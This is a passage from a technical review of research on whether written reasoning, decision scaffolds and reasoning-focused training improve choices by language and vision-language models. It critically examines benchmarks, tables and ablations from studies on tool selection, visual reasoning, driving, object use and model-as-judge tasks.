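Going from 8 to 24 calls raised the majority vote's score by 10.2 points. At 24 calls, SC² scored 1.6 points higher than the majority vote. Most of the improvement in this test came from the extra calls, and the 1.6-point difference was too small to establish a benefit from structured comparison with so few pairs.

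### Reasoning about each option separately

APriCoT (Agnostically Primed Chain-of-Thought) has the model reason about each option separately, so that it cannot skip any. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Reasoning Beyond Bias* with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option exam questions.

For the box, APriCoT would show the model all three objects and ask for a step-by-step evaluation of the key. It would then ask whether the key is the best choice and record the probability of "Yes". It would do this ten times and average the probabilities. After repeating the process for the spoon and the sponge, it would choose the object with the highest average. The ordinary CoT condition also produced ten reasoning texts, but it reused each one to judge every option.

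| Method | Reasoning texts per question | Accuracy | Variation that letter preference explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0 | 38.0% | 68% |
| Ordinary CoT | 10 | 35.6% | 93% |
| APriCoT | 40 | 42.8% | 35% |

The last column concerns the model's preference among the letters A to D when all four options have the same meaningless content. This preference should have little to do with the right answers, but with ordinary CoT it accounted for nearly all of the variation in how often the model chose each letter. The model chose C most of the time and never chose D. Moore and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, but the model unexpectedly tended to avoid the letters it had preferred when the options were meaningless, and they do not explain why.

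APriCoT used four times as many reasoning texts as ordinary CoT, so the two methods were not compared at equal computation. Each text was also limited to 100 tokens, which had to cover all four options in ordinary CoT but only one in APriCoT. Ordinary CoT with ten texts did slightly worse than using no reasoning texts, which suggests that more text alone is not enough, but a condition with 40 ordinary texts would have tested this directly.

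The gain is plausible evidence that considering every option helps, at least for a small model from 2024. It is weaker evidence that direct comparison helps, because APriCoT never has the model judge whether the key is better than the spoon. All three scores are also low for a test on which guessing would get 25%, so the unusual way of obtaining answers may have caused some of the bias that APriCoT reduced.

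### Computing a choice from a table

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, took the idea of a scaffold further by having the model calculate a score for each option. The method has four steps:

1. The model builds a table of the possible actions and their attributes, and notes any constraints.
2. It weights each attribute by its relevance to the goal, and drops those with a weight below a threshold.
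3. It gives each remaining attribute a numerical value and sets up a formula for the total.
4. It chooses the action with the highest total that meets the constraints, and explains the choice.

If rᵢⱼ is the value of attribute j for action i and wᵢⱼ is its weight, the total, or utility, is

U(i) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼrᵢⱼ.

For the box, a model might give the edge a weight of 0.9, rigidity 0.6 and absorbency 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 removes absorbency. If the key has values of 0.9 for its edge and 1.0 for rigidity, its utility is 0.81 + 0.60 = 1.41. A spoon with values of 0.2 and 1.0 gets 0.18 + 0.60 = 0.78. Rigidity adds 0.60 to both, so the choice depends on the edge, as it should.

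Chen and colleagues tested the method on 200 medical triage scenarios and on two sets of 120 investment decisions, one about which fruit to plant and one about which stock to buy. In the triage scenarios, the right choice matched a stated principle, such as a high or low emphasis on fairness. The results below are for GPT-4o.

| Task | Direct | Step by step | Vote among three answers | DecisionFlow |
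|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | 55.0% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 79.3% |
| Fruit | 50.8% | 56.7% | 48.3% | 76.7% |
| Stocks | 26.7% | 24.2% | 27.5% | 64.7% |

These gains are larger than those of SC² or APriCoT, but the triage result depends heavily on the threshold. DecisionFlow scored 79.3% at a threshold of 0.3 and between 53.5% and 61.5% at the other four thresholds tested, so it beat the step-by-step prompt only at 0.3. If the researchers chose 0.3 because it worked best on these scenarios, the reported gain is too high.

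The 120 decisions in each investment set also amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests, because they are all the combinations of two or more items from the same seven fruits or seven stocks. The most profitable stock appears in 63 of the 120 combinations, so a method that correctly favours it gets at least 52.5% right. A method that favours a poor stock will fail on most of the larger combinations. This could explain why the direct prompt got none of the six-stock decisions right, and it makes DecisionFlow's apparent robustness to longer lists hard to interpret. The baselines are also uncertain, since a more detailed table in the paper gives the step-by-step result for fruit as 31.7% instead of 56.7%.

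DecisionFlow uses several calls per decision, and the study has no baseline that uses the same number of calls. Some evidence suggests that the extra calls alone did not produce the improvement. Without weighting and filtering, the rest of the procedure scored 50.8% on triage, well below the single step-by-step prompt. Adding only weighting raised the score to 59.5%, and adding only filtering raised it to 53.0%. If the threshold result holds up, DecisionFlow seems to help by keeping irrelevant attributes from influencing the choice.

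A model does not always follow the calculation it writes out. Chen and colleagues describe an error in which the model calculated a utility of 1.26 for the first strategy and 1.17 for the second, then labelled the second optimal. The weights can also hide a preference. In another example, a paramedic can save either an injured bystander or the suspected bomber, and the model gave survival probability a weight of 0.85 for the bystander and 0.90 for the bomber. That difference was too small to change the result, but unequal weights for the same attribute could give the highest score to an option the model favoured from the start. Human reviewers rated the step that assigns weights and filters attributes the least accurate of the four.

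### A reasoning step in tool selection

In tool selection, the right candidate may be missing from the list because a search engine first narrows thousands of tools to a few. A longer list is more likely to include the right one. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), success rose as the list grew to 20 tools and did not improve further at 30. Comparing the candidates still helped, since a model that chose from the list did about 13% better than a rule that always took the search engine's top result.

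Dai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSearcher*, found a similar limit. Their model searches a library of more than 16,000 tools over several turns and then names the set it needs. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, performance improved slightly as the number of tools returned per search rose from 5 to 10 to 20, but fell sharply at 40. Distraction may not be the only cause. The standard test settings limited search results to 4,096 tokens per turn. If the same limit applied here, 40 descriptions would have had only about 100 tokens each.

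The September 2026 study also tested a version that wrote a reasoning step before every search. Dai and colleagues measured Match and F1 on 765 tasks. Match is the share of tasks in which the model named exactly the right set of tools. F1 gives partial credit by balancing the share of the model's chosen tools that are right against the share of the right tools that it chose.

| Model | Reasoning step | F1 | Match |
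|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 0.531 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 0.496 | 0.331 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.513 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.462 | 0.226 |

For Qwen3-4B, the reasoning step moved Match and F1 in opposite directions. This can happen if a model gets a few more sets exactly right but makes worse mistakes on the rest. Suppose one version gets three of ten tasks exactly right and has an F1 of 0.5 on the other seven, for an average F1 of 0.65. A second version that gets four exactly right but scores 0.3 on the other six averages only 0.58. The second version would look better in a study that reported only Match and worse in one that reported only F1.

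The rise in Match amounts to about 11 of the 765 tasks, so it could be chance. Qwen2.5-7B did worse on both metrics. The models had also written the reasoning step during training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a prompt. Dai and colleagues noticed that the reasoning often only paraphrased the user's request, which does not help distinguish one tool from another.

Switching on native reasoning did not help either. It lowered F1 in three general-purpose models without the special training, from 0.443 to 0.392 for Qwen3-14B, from 0.423 to 0.388 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.461 to 0.268 for Qwen3.6-27B. The models had to write their own search queries, and Dai and colleagues suggest the added reasoning may have steered those queries away from the tools needed.

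## Whether written steps bring the evidence into the decision

A model can compare candidates well only if it has their properties right. In the text version of the taped box problem, the prompt states that the key has a serrated edge. With a photograph instead, the model has to find the edge itself, and a scaffold makes it write down what it found. That description can help the model use the evidence in its choice, but if it is wrong, the model may rely on the mistake instead.

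### How a written claim competes with an image

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. An encoder turns the image into numerical vectors, called visual tokens, which are added to the model's input along with the question. Each word the model writes is added to the same input. When the model names an object as its answer, it computes P(a | I, q, r), the probability of answer a given the image I, the question q and the reasoning text r. The image is still available at this point, so the model could use it to answer correctly even if r contains a false sentence.

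A sentence that the model writes from an image adds no evidence about the scene beyond what the image contains. A model that treats the sentence as a separate report counts one observation twice. Suppose the photograph alone makes the key four times as probable as the spoon, but the model wrongly writes that the key's edge is smooth. If that sentence counts as an independent report favouring the spoon by 20 to 1, the odds for the key become 4 × 1/20, or 1 to 5. A correct sentence can strengthen the right choice in the same way. It also puts a visual detail into words, which may make the detail easier for the model to use in later steps.

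### Gains and losses by task

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 12 kinds of task with images. For the 14 models without native reasoning, they compared a CoT prompt with a request for a direct answer. The table shows the six tasks for which they give average changes.

| Task | Average change with the CoT prompt, in points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
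| Questions about several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Locating a described object (visual grounding) | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

On logic and algorithm puzzles, larger models often gained and smaller ones often lost.

Two of their examples suggest why the tasks differ. In a geometry problem, four angles of x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2 form a straight line. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 168 directly, but with reasoning it wrote out the equation and reached the correct 144. In a counting problem with nine objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven and answered seven. The geometry problem is mostly algebra once the model has read four labels. Counting depends almost entirely on seeing the objects, and the model's list left out two of them, which made its answer wrong.

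Most tasks had about 200 questions and each model answered them once, so a five-point change in a single model could be chance. The averages are less sensitive to chance. The loss in visual grounding may be partly due to the prompts, which asked for both coordinates and "the option's letter", although the task has no options.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found similarly uneven effects in *BEAR*, a benchmark of 4,469 questions on 14 skills that a robot needs, such as pointing to part of an object or judging its direction. Across 20 models, CoT prompts mostly changed scores by less than 10%, and sometimes lowered them.

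The researchers also sorted GPT-4o's errors by cause. Perception accounted for 54.8%, reasoning for 22.4%, and a mixture of the two for the rest. In one case, the model mistook a poster for the journal in the question and then worked out directions from the wrong object. More reasoning steps would not have corrected that mistake. Giving GPT-5 tools for detecting objects, estimating depth and recording spatial relations raised its score by 9.1 points, to about 61%. Unlike a CoT prompt, the tools supplied visual information that the model had not extracted.

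### Unreadable answers and reversed ones

An average can also hide failures unrelated to reasoning. In *TriViewBench*, Chen and Guo (2026) tested 18 models on computer-generated scenes of stacked objects, each shown from the front, the side and above. CoT prompting lowered overall accuracy by only 0.16 points. It lowered accuracy by 4.89 points on simple judgments, such as the relative position of two objects, but raised it by 0.92 points on counting and by 4.17 points on tasks that require reconstructing the whole scene, such as listing the heights of all the towers.

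If the average weights all 18 models equally, two models account for about 4.6 points of the 4.89-point average loss on simple judgments, and the other 16 hardly changed on average. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B fell from 43% to about zero because it could not follow the longer reply format, so the scoring program could not read its answers. InternVL3.5-38B lost 40.2 points, which Chen and Guo attribute to long reasoning that overturned correct initial judgments.

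InternVL3.5-38B could evidently produce readable answers after reasoning, since it and three other large open-weight models all improved on scene reconstruction, by an average of 17 points. But most questions were scored by exact match, and replies were cut off at 2,048 tokens, so some of the model's 40-point loss may come from correct answers in the wrong format or from unfinished replies.

Model size does not explain all the variation. Small models lost an average of 2.9 points on scene reconstruction, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best direct score, lost 29.5. The way models miscounted may explain why reasoning made so little difference on counting. They usually counted too few objects in a single view but more often counted too many with all three views, apparently because they counted the same object again when they saw it from another side. A written inventory of each view would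 repeat that mistake unless the model also worked out which entries refer to the same object.

### Whether models stop looking

One explanation for the losses is that a model looks at the image early and then attends mainly to its own text. Jin and colleagues divided reasoning texts into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the models reconsidered the image or their argument. The models reconsidered their argument most often around the middle of the text, while they returned to the image steadily less as the text went on. Their internal attention also shifted from visual tokens to reasoning tokens.

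Both trends could also arise in sound reasoning. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to count plain descriptions of the image as visual reflection, and it makes sense to describe a picture before calculating. Attention weights sum to one, so a fixed number of visual tokens tends to get a smaller share as the text grows. In a third test, the researchers covered crucial parts of the images with mosaics. The models expressed more doubt but still seldom declined to answer, which is harder to reconcile with sound reasoning.

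In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report that with a chain-of-thought prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 79.2% on charts and from 70.8% to 67.0% on CV-Bench, a test of visual detail. It fell only slightly, from 86.3% to 85.7%, on CLEVR, which asks about simple geometric scenes. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute the losses to premature answers and weak access to visual tokens.

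To measure whether the answer depends on the image, the researchers replaced the image with a blank one at each of the T positions in the reasoning text and kept the text. Visual dependence is the average change in the score of the correct answer:

D = (1/T) Σₜ [log p(a | I, q, r₁…rₜ) − log p(a | blank, q, r₁…rₜ)].

On charts, D was 0.06 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.97 for the 7-billion-parameter version. This means that seeing the chart multiplied the correct answer's score by about 1.06 in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger one.

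A low D is hard to interpret because the formula uses reasoning texts from the dataset's annotations, which can already state the chart's values. A model that takes the values from the text no longer needs the chart, and that is how written evidence should work. The commitment measure is similarly ambiguous. It tracks how early the correct answer becomes probable, so a high value may mean that the model read the chart correctly at once.

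Results for the two models with a direct comparison also fit the diagnosis poorly. Both lost the most accuracy on charts, where their visual dependence was highest (0.97 and 0.72), and the least on CLEVR, where it was about 0.5. Early answers and weak visual access may contribute to the losses, but these measurements do not show that they cause them.

### One false sentence

A more direct test changes the reasoning and keeps the image the same. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) did this in *Seeing Is Not Checking* with ten open-weight models that have native reasoning. They inserted one true, false or neutral sentence at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue freely. One neutral sentence, for example, stated that the model would examine the image carefully. They analysed only questions that the model answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and after a true one, so a failure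 could not simply mean that the question was too hard.

They also ran versions that replaced the image with text. For photographs, the text was a description that included the relevant fact among other details. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Material | Neutral sentence, image | False sentence, image | False sentence, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94% | 50% | 86% |
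| Charts | 96% | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics problems | 94% | 78% | 87% |

In one example, Kimi-VL-A3B correctly identified a cap as black. After a false sentence, it answered red even though the picture was still in its input, but it answered black when a written description replaced the picture. Uncertainty about the image does not explain such errors, because even on photographs where a model had given its original answer a probability above 0.99, it recovered from the false sentence only 47.5% of the time.

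Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84% of the photographs, while ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered on only 16%. Increasing model size helped only partly. In the Qwen3.5 family, recovery on photographs was 37% at both 4 and 9 billion parameters and 50% at 35 billion, while recovery from text was already 89% at 4 billion.

These results count against lost attention as the main cause. Models that accepted the false sentence still attended to the object in question, and amplifying attention to the image changed recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 points in the two models tested. A model can therefore attend to the right part of the image and still fail to use that evidence against a claim already in its text. Pan, Xu and Shen had gained 2.6 points by redirecting attention while the model wrote its answer, but they were studying the models' ordinary errors.

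Recovery also depended on the wording and location of the false claim. It fell further when the claim began with "Looking at the image", which suggests that a scaffold's heading for observed properties might make a wrong description harder to correct. When Lyu and colleagues moved the claim from the reasoning to the user's prompt, Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64%, but Gemma-4-26B's fell from 84% to 37%. A model's tendency to defer to its own text is evidently separate from its tendency to defer to a user.

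A checking step can introduce errors as well as remove them. Step 4 of the box scaffold is an instruction to check each object against the task. The researchers tested a similar step by adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false sentence. Recovery on photographs rose in all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. On charts, however, Qwen3.6-35B's recovery fell by 14.5 points, and when the inserted sentence was true, the model kept its correct answer only 80% of the time.

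Training on examples of recovery worked better. It raised InternVL3.5-8B's overall recovery from 61% to 88%, while a control version trained on the same questions with true sentences reached 70%. The models can evidently use the image to check a claim but do not do so reliably.

The experiment shows what happens after a false claim appears, but not how often models write one themselves. It also places the claim at the beginning, where everything that follows can build on it. The recovery rates from text are more relevant to a decision based on a written description, such as the original box prompt.

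### When reasoning controls a driving decision

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) studied models that turn camera images into actions. Most of the data came from cars made by Li Auto. In the navigation task, the model sees an underground garage and has a goal, such as finding the exit. It writes a description of the scene and an analysis, states a decision, and then gives the command. The researchers trained versions with and without the written reasoning, starting from three models of increasing ability, and scored the commands with F1.

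| Training before the navigation task | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic matching of images and text | 63.73 | 68.89 | +5.16 |
| General driving data added | 70.40 | 69.13 | −1.27 |
| Traffic signs and markings added | 73.49 | 72.14 | −1.35 |

Reasoning helped the weakest model and slightly hurt the two stronger ones. To test whether the stronger models were ignoring their reasoning, the researchers replaced the strongest model's reasoning text just before it gave the command, leaving the image and the model's weights unchanged. The replacement always described a right-turn exit sign and ended with a decision to turn right. F1 fell from 72.14 to 11.84. A model that always followed this text would be correct only in scenes where turning right was correct, so we would expect a very low score if the model almost always followed it.

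In a second test, the researchers kept the model's own description of the scene but switched the directions in the decision. F1 fell to 16.80. Lin, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model follows the reasoning's conclusion and does not merely copy words. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the switched directions are exactly the words that a copying model would copy.

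In their example, the altered passage still mentions a left-turn sign for the elevator but ends with a decision to turn right. A model that follows it goes against both the image and the evidence in the text. The written conclusion therefore determines the command, and the written evidence may have little influence once that conclusion is there.

In the box example, a cleaner test would change "serrated" to "smooth" in the line about the key and cut the text off before it recommends any object. If the model then switched to the spoon, that would show that the written property affects its choice. A control using an irrelevant passage of the same length would show how much any disruption to the text affects the choice. The driving paper describes such a control but reports no result for it.

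The text had much less effect on a second task, in which the model plots a path of five points. The mismatched text raised the average position error from 1.83 to 2.00 meters. A phrase such as "steer right" is enough to choose between turns, but it doesn't specify most of a path.

The same contrast appears in the log probability of the correct decision. For navigation, replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding lowered it by 1.81, and replacing the image with a black frame lowered it by 0.25. For paths, the same replacements lowered it by 0.09 and 0.48.

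### Why control does not guarantee improvement

Reasoning can control a choice without improving it, so the two effects need different comparisons. Changing the text while keeping the image the same tests whether reasoning controls the choice. In navigation, mismatched text lowered the score by 60 points. Comparing decisions made with and without reasoning tests whether it improves the choice, and for the same model, reasoning lowered the score by 1.35 points.

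A simple model shows how both can be true. Let k be the share of decisions that follow the written conclusion, s the accuracy of those conclusions, and d the accuracy the model would have without them. If k does not depend on how hard the case is, accuracy with reasoning is ks + (1 − k)d, and the gain is

[ks + (1 − k)d] − d = k(s − d).

How much the written steps control the decision limits the size of their effect, and whether they help or hurt depends on how good they are compared with the model's direct decision. If k is 0.95, written conclusions that are right 69% of the time add about 5 points to a model that would otherwise score 64%, and take about 4 points from one that would score 73%. The driving results roughly fit this pattern. Scores without reasoning rose by almost 10 points from the weakest model to the strongest, but scores with reasoning rose by only 3.

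Better reasoning text should then help even a strong model, and it helped slightly. Training on shorter reasoning, with an average of 0.3 irrelevant scene details instead of 4.2, raised F1 from 72.14 to 73.85, just above the 73.49 without reasoning. The paper's example of the new format also omits the sentence that states the decision, so the model has no written conclusion to copy.

Putting the explanation after the decision worked better still, with an F1 of 74.50. That model was trained differently, but another version learned both orders, which allows a comparison using the same weights. It scored 71.71 when it explained first and 74.04 when it decided first. An explanation written after the decision cannot influence it, so any benefit over the version without explanations must come from training on them.

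On a set of robot manipulation tasks, the model OpenVLA succeeded in 62.0% of trials without reasoning, 67.1% when it reasoned before acting and 69.2% when it acted before reasoning. Reasoning first was therefore associated with a higher success rate than no reasoning, although the 62.0% figure comes from earlier work. The difference between the two orders is about 19 of 900 trials, which could be due to chance.

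The test most similar to a scaffold involved no training. The researchers changed only whether the prompt asked for the answer or the explanation first, and tried both orders with two general-purpose video models on three benchmarks. Both models scored higher on every benchmark when they answered first, by 1.1 to 4.1 points. The researchers did not test answers without explanations or alter the explanations, so the test does not show how strongly the explanations controlled the answers.

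The driving models were trained on 175,000 navigation examples in which the reasoning came before the command and agreed with it, so they could reliably predict the right command by following the reasoning. The layout hypothesis is too strong for models trained to reason before acting, since changing their text changes what they do. A model that is only prompted to write out its steps has not had that training, and its text may control its decisions more or less than the driving models' text does.

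## Models trained to reason before choosing

A structured prompt can instruct a model to inspect the options and reject unsuitable ones before choosing, but it doesn't change the model's weights. In training, a developer can reward the choice itself by having the model write many pieces of reasoning, scoring each by the choice it leads to, and adjusting the weights to make the higher-scoring reasoning more likely.

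*StartLux-Decision* describes such a reward for AutoThink, a family of models with 4 to 27 billion parameters that choose from a fixed list of options. The model gives each option a probability, writes its reasoning, and then gives each option a new probability. If S measures how close the probabilities are to the correct answer, the reward is

S(after) − S(before) − λ · max(0, length − B).

The last term is a small penalty for each token beyond a budget B, which was 3,072 for the released models.

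Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 0.30 for the key, 0.60 for the spoon and 0.10 for the sponge. A simple choice for S is the negative Brier score, which is minus the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the key, 0 for the others). S starts at −0.86. If the model reasons that a rounded edge would slide off the tape, and the probabilities move to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, S rises to about −0.07, for a reward of about 0.80. If it instead argues for the spoon, and the probabilities move to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the reward is about −0.68. Both texts could complete all five steps of the scaffold, and a prompt cannot favour the better one.

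This reward affected the length of the reasoning more than accuracy. The StartLux team had first trained its models to choose directly, which damaged their ability to reason. When prompted to reason, the 9-billion-parameter model reached the length limit on about 70% of questions. The team then trained each model on 4,000 to 21,000 written examples of reasoning before applying the reward. For the largest model, accuracy on paired cases barely changed during the reward stage (87.2% before, 86.9% after). The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.9%, with clear gains on cases where its reasoning had previously failed to finish.

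### Learning to inspect objects

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tried both prompting and training on household objects in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*. In a pilot, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 tasks with pictures and compared a direct prompt with a scaffold that told the model to list the tools, divide them into parts, infer their properties, derive affordances and check the constraints. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. The scaffold improved constraint coverage, tool use and creativity, but correctness rose only marginally.

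The researchers then built MM-CreativityBench, which has 333 test tasks. The model gets a picture of a scene, and at each turn it can inspect an object, inspect a part of an object, or answer. An answer counts as fully correct only if it names both the right object and the right part, such as the key and its serrated edge. The 868 training tasks share no scenes, objects or parts with the test tasks.

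To make the training examples, the researchers kept a list of objects and parts still to inspect. Inspecting an object adds its promising parts to the list. Inspecting a part removes it from the list and records whether its properties suit the task. Once the list is empty, the model compares the suitable parts and answers.

At each turn, the researchers generated three responses to the same situation:

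- **A guided response** draws on a database of object properties and, where necessary, the correct answer.
- **An unguided response** uses only what a model would see in the test.
- **A misleading response** reads fluently but contains a planted mistake, such as an invented property.

For example, after the model looks at the spoon, a guided response might describe its rounded edge and move on to the key, while a misleading response might describe a thin edge that slices tape.

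Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the guided responses, using 19,533 examples. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned from 5,000 pairs to prefer the guided response to a rejected one. The standard DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ( β · ( log π(r⁺|c)/π₀(r⁺|c) − log π(r⁻|c)/π₀(r⁻|c) ) ),

where c is the conversation so far, r⁺ the preferred response, r⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ the model before this stage. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the pair counts. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The method therefore widens a margin between two pieces of reasoning, much as a better comparison would widen the gold margin between two objects.

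The table shows results with the misleading responses as the rejected ones.

| Model and training | Right object | Right object and part | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no added training | 39.3% | 15.6% | 18.9 |
| Imitation only | 36.9% | 20.4% | 17.9 |
| Preference pairs only | 54.7% | 24.0% | 12.8 |
| Both | 58.3% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no added training | 44.1% | 19.2% | 13.5 |
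| Imitation only | 58.9% | 27.3% | 15.6 |
| Preference pairs only | 50.8% | 26.1% | 9.1 |
| Both | 58.3% | 39.3% | 8.1 |

These gains are much larger than any a scaffold produced on household objects. The best model without this training, Qwen3-VL-32B, got 24.0% fully right, and GPT-5.4 got 19.2%. The fully trained versions still scored 38.4% and 34.5% under a stricter format that required them to put their reasoning and actions into JSON.

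Most of the improvement seems to come from the model choosing the right part more often after inspecting it. The reported rates imply that the original 4-billion-parameter model inspected the right part in about 28% of tasks and chose it in about half of those. After both stages of training, it inspected the right part in about 37% of tasks and chose it almost every time. In 97% of its remaining errors, the trained model still committed early, answering without ever inspecting the right part.

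Training also taught the models facts about objects and which kinds of answers the benchmark accepts. Qian and colleagues built the training and test tasks from the same database, and they did not train a control group on the same facts without the inspection steps. Each task has only one accepted answer. In one, a metal hook is pressing into a bathroom wall, and the accepted solution is a rubber pad from a shower rod. An untrained model chose a towel, which might also protect the wall. Some of the gain may come from learning which of several workable answers is marked correct in the database.

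### Pairs that turn on one fact

*DecisionPivot*, the October 2026 benchmark behind the shipping-fee example, tests directly whether a choice follows from the evidence. Its main part has 7,800 cases from 13 kinds of task, such as checking a booking for conflicts or applying a company policy. A program generates each case and computes the answer. For each kind of task, an author who had not read that program wrote a separate solver, and its answers matched the program's on every case.

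Most cases come in pairs that differ in one decisive fact, and some tasks use groups of three or four. If G is the set of groups, the score for one kind of task is

pair accuracy = (1/|G|) Σ_g Π_i 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ),

where i runs over the cases in group g, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, yᵢ is the correct one, and the function 1(·) equals 1 if they match and 0 if not. A single error makes the product zero. The benchmark averages this score over the 13 tasks. Random guessing would score 16.1%, and 19 of the 40 specialised decision models scored less.

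Scoring whole groups of items exposes shortcuts that raise ordinary accuracy. One task is to decide whether an edit to a contract changes the answer in a particular case. A reader who ignored the facts of the case could get 66.7% of the items right, but would get every item right in only one of the 201 groups.

A pair for the taped box could be about whether the key can saw through the tape. The answer is yes in the version where the key's edge is serrated and no in the version where it is smooth. The probabilities of "yes" in the table are invented. The last column uses AutoThink's rule, which adds a quarter of the probability before reasoning to three quarters of the probability after it.

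| Key's edge | Correct answer | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serrated | Yes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Smooth | No | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Before reasoning, the model gives "yes" a lower probability when the edge is smooth, but it still answers yes both times and so fails the pair. After reasoning, it answers both correctly. Real models often fail in the same way, because the decisive fact affects their probabilities but not enough to change the answer. Perplexity Decider, a model with 27 billion parameters, gave the higher probability of "yes" to the right member in 92.3% of yes-or-no pairs but answered both members correctly in only 74.1%.

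More reasoning was associated with better scores. On a subset of 1,296 cases, GLM-5.3 scored 81.5% at its lowest reasoning setting and 93.5% at a higher one, while its average reasoning grew from 121 to 265 tokens. The lower setting still includes hidden reasoning, so this comparison has no direct-answer baseline. The runs also differed in sampling and output budget, since the lower setting used a temperature of 0 and a budget of 8,192 tokens, while the higher one used the provider's default sampling and a budget of 32,768.

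### AutoThink with and without reasoning

AutoThink first gives each option a probability without writing any reasoning. If the highest is at least 0.9, it answers at once. Otherwise it writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and combines the two sets of probabilities as in the table above. In one case from the benchmark, a company policy sent requests under a legal hold to a human reviewer, except for exports of fewer than 100 records, and the request covered eight. The model first gave "escalate" a probability of 0.57 and the correct answer, "approve", 0.41. It then went through the rules in 159 tokens of reasoning and found the exception, after which "approve" had a probability of 0.995.

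The largest AutoThink model scored 86.9% on the paired cases, and Instant, a version that never reasons, scored 75.4%. On 35 public test sets, where 0 means chance and 100 means perfect, AutoThink scored 58.9 and Instant 59.4. The difference is well within AutoThink's margin of error (57.7 to 60.3), although AutoThink wrote out reasoning on about two thirds of those questions.

AutoThink's advantage on the pairs comes from the harder cases. On the easiest of three levels, it scored 89.2% and Instant scored 90.7%. On the hardest level, where cases have more entries or more complicated rules, it scored 82.2% and Instant scored 65.3%. The results also vary sharply by task.

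| Task | Instant | AutoThink |
|---|---|---|
| Find the case at a given place in a queue | 35.8% | 83.6% |
| Find the ledger entry that does not match | 42.8% | 87.6% |
| Check a record against every filter | 46.0% | 83.7% |
| Decide whether a contract edit matters | 97.5% | 80.6% |
| Check whether software versions install together | 99.7% | 84.7% |
| Apply a policy to a case | 100.0% | 86.1% |

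AutoThink did better than Instant on seven tasks and worse on six. The large gains are on tasks with sorting, matching or arithmetic, as the theory of written computation would predict. Reasoning cannot be the whole cause of the losses, because AutoThink failed about 160 more groups than Instant across those six tasks, but its reasoning turned only 94 correct answers into wrong ones in the entire benchmark. The reasoning also corrected 1,783 errors.

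Instant and AutoThink differ in more than reasoning. In some of Instant's layers, the representation of each word can draw on later words in the prompt, and Instant's weights are an average over several training runs. With reasoning switched off, AutoThink scored only 48.0%, and switching it on added 38.9 points. That put AutoThink only 11.5 points ahead of Instant, the team's best direct-answer model. The smaller figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for reasoning.

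The team behind the benchmark has an interest in these results. All six people who wrote *StartLux-Decision* are among the ten who wrote *DecisionPivot*, which acknowledges the overlap and calls for independent evaluation. The team says it did not use the benchmark to choose training data, model versions or settings. *StartLux-Decision* claims that AutoThink outperforms every other system tested, including GLM-5.3, but this is true only when GLM-5.3 runs at its lowest setting. On the 1,296-case subset, GLM-5.3 scored 93.5% at the higher setting, while AutoThink scored 85.9%.

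### Judging two answers

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. The judge receives both candidates in full, so the task is a small grounded decision. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, September 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges, with native reasoning off and on. Each model judged answer pairs from RewardBench, a collection in which the better answer is known, and received each pair in both orders. Each cell gives accuracy without native reasoning, then with it.

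| Category | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64.0%, 83.0% | 86.5%, 93.0% | 95.1%, 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 44.5%, 46.6% | 46.6%, 60.1% | 60.1%, 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8%, 48.1% | 71.6%, 71.7% | 84.2%, 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5%, 70.3% | 65.8%, 86.9% | 77.1%, 96.1% |

Each model has the same weights in both modes, so differences in training data cannot explain the gains. Native reasoning helped most consistently in the reasoning category, by 19 to 21 points. That category consists of mathematics and code, where a judge can solve the problem itself and then look for the matching answer. The largest model's gain of 18.7 points on difficult chat is better evidence that reasoning improves how a judge compares answers, because the paired answers there often differ in subtle ways.

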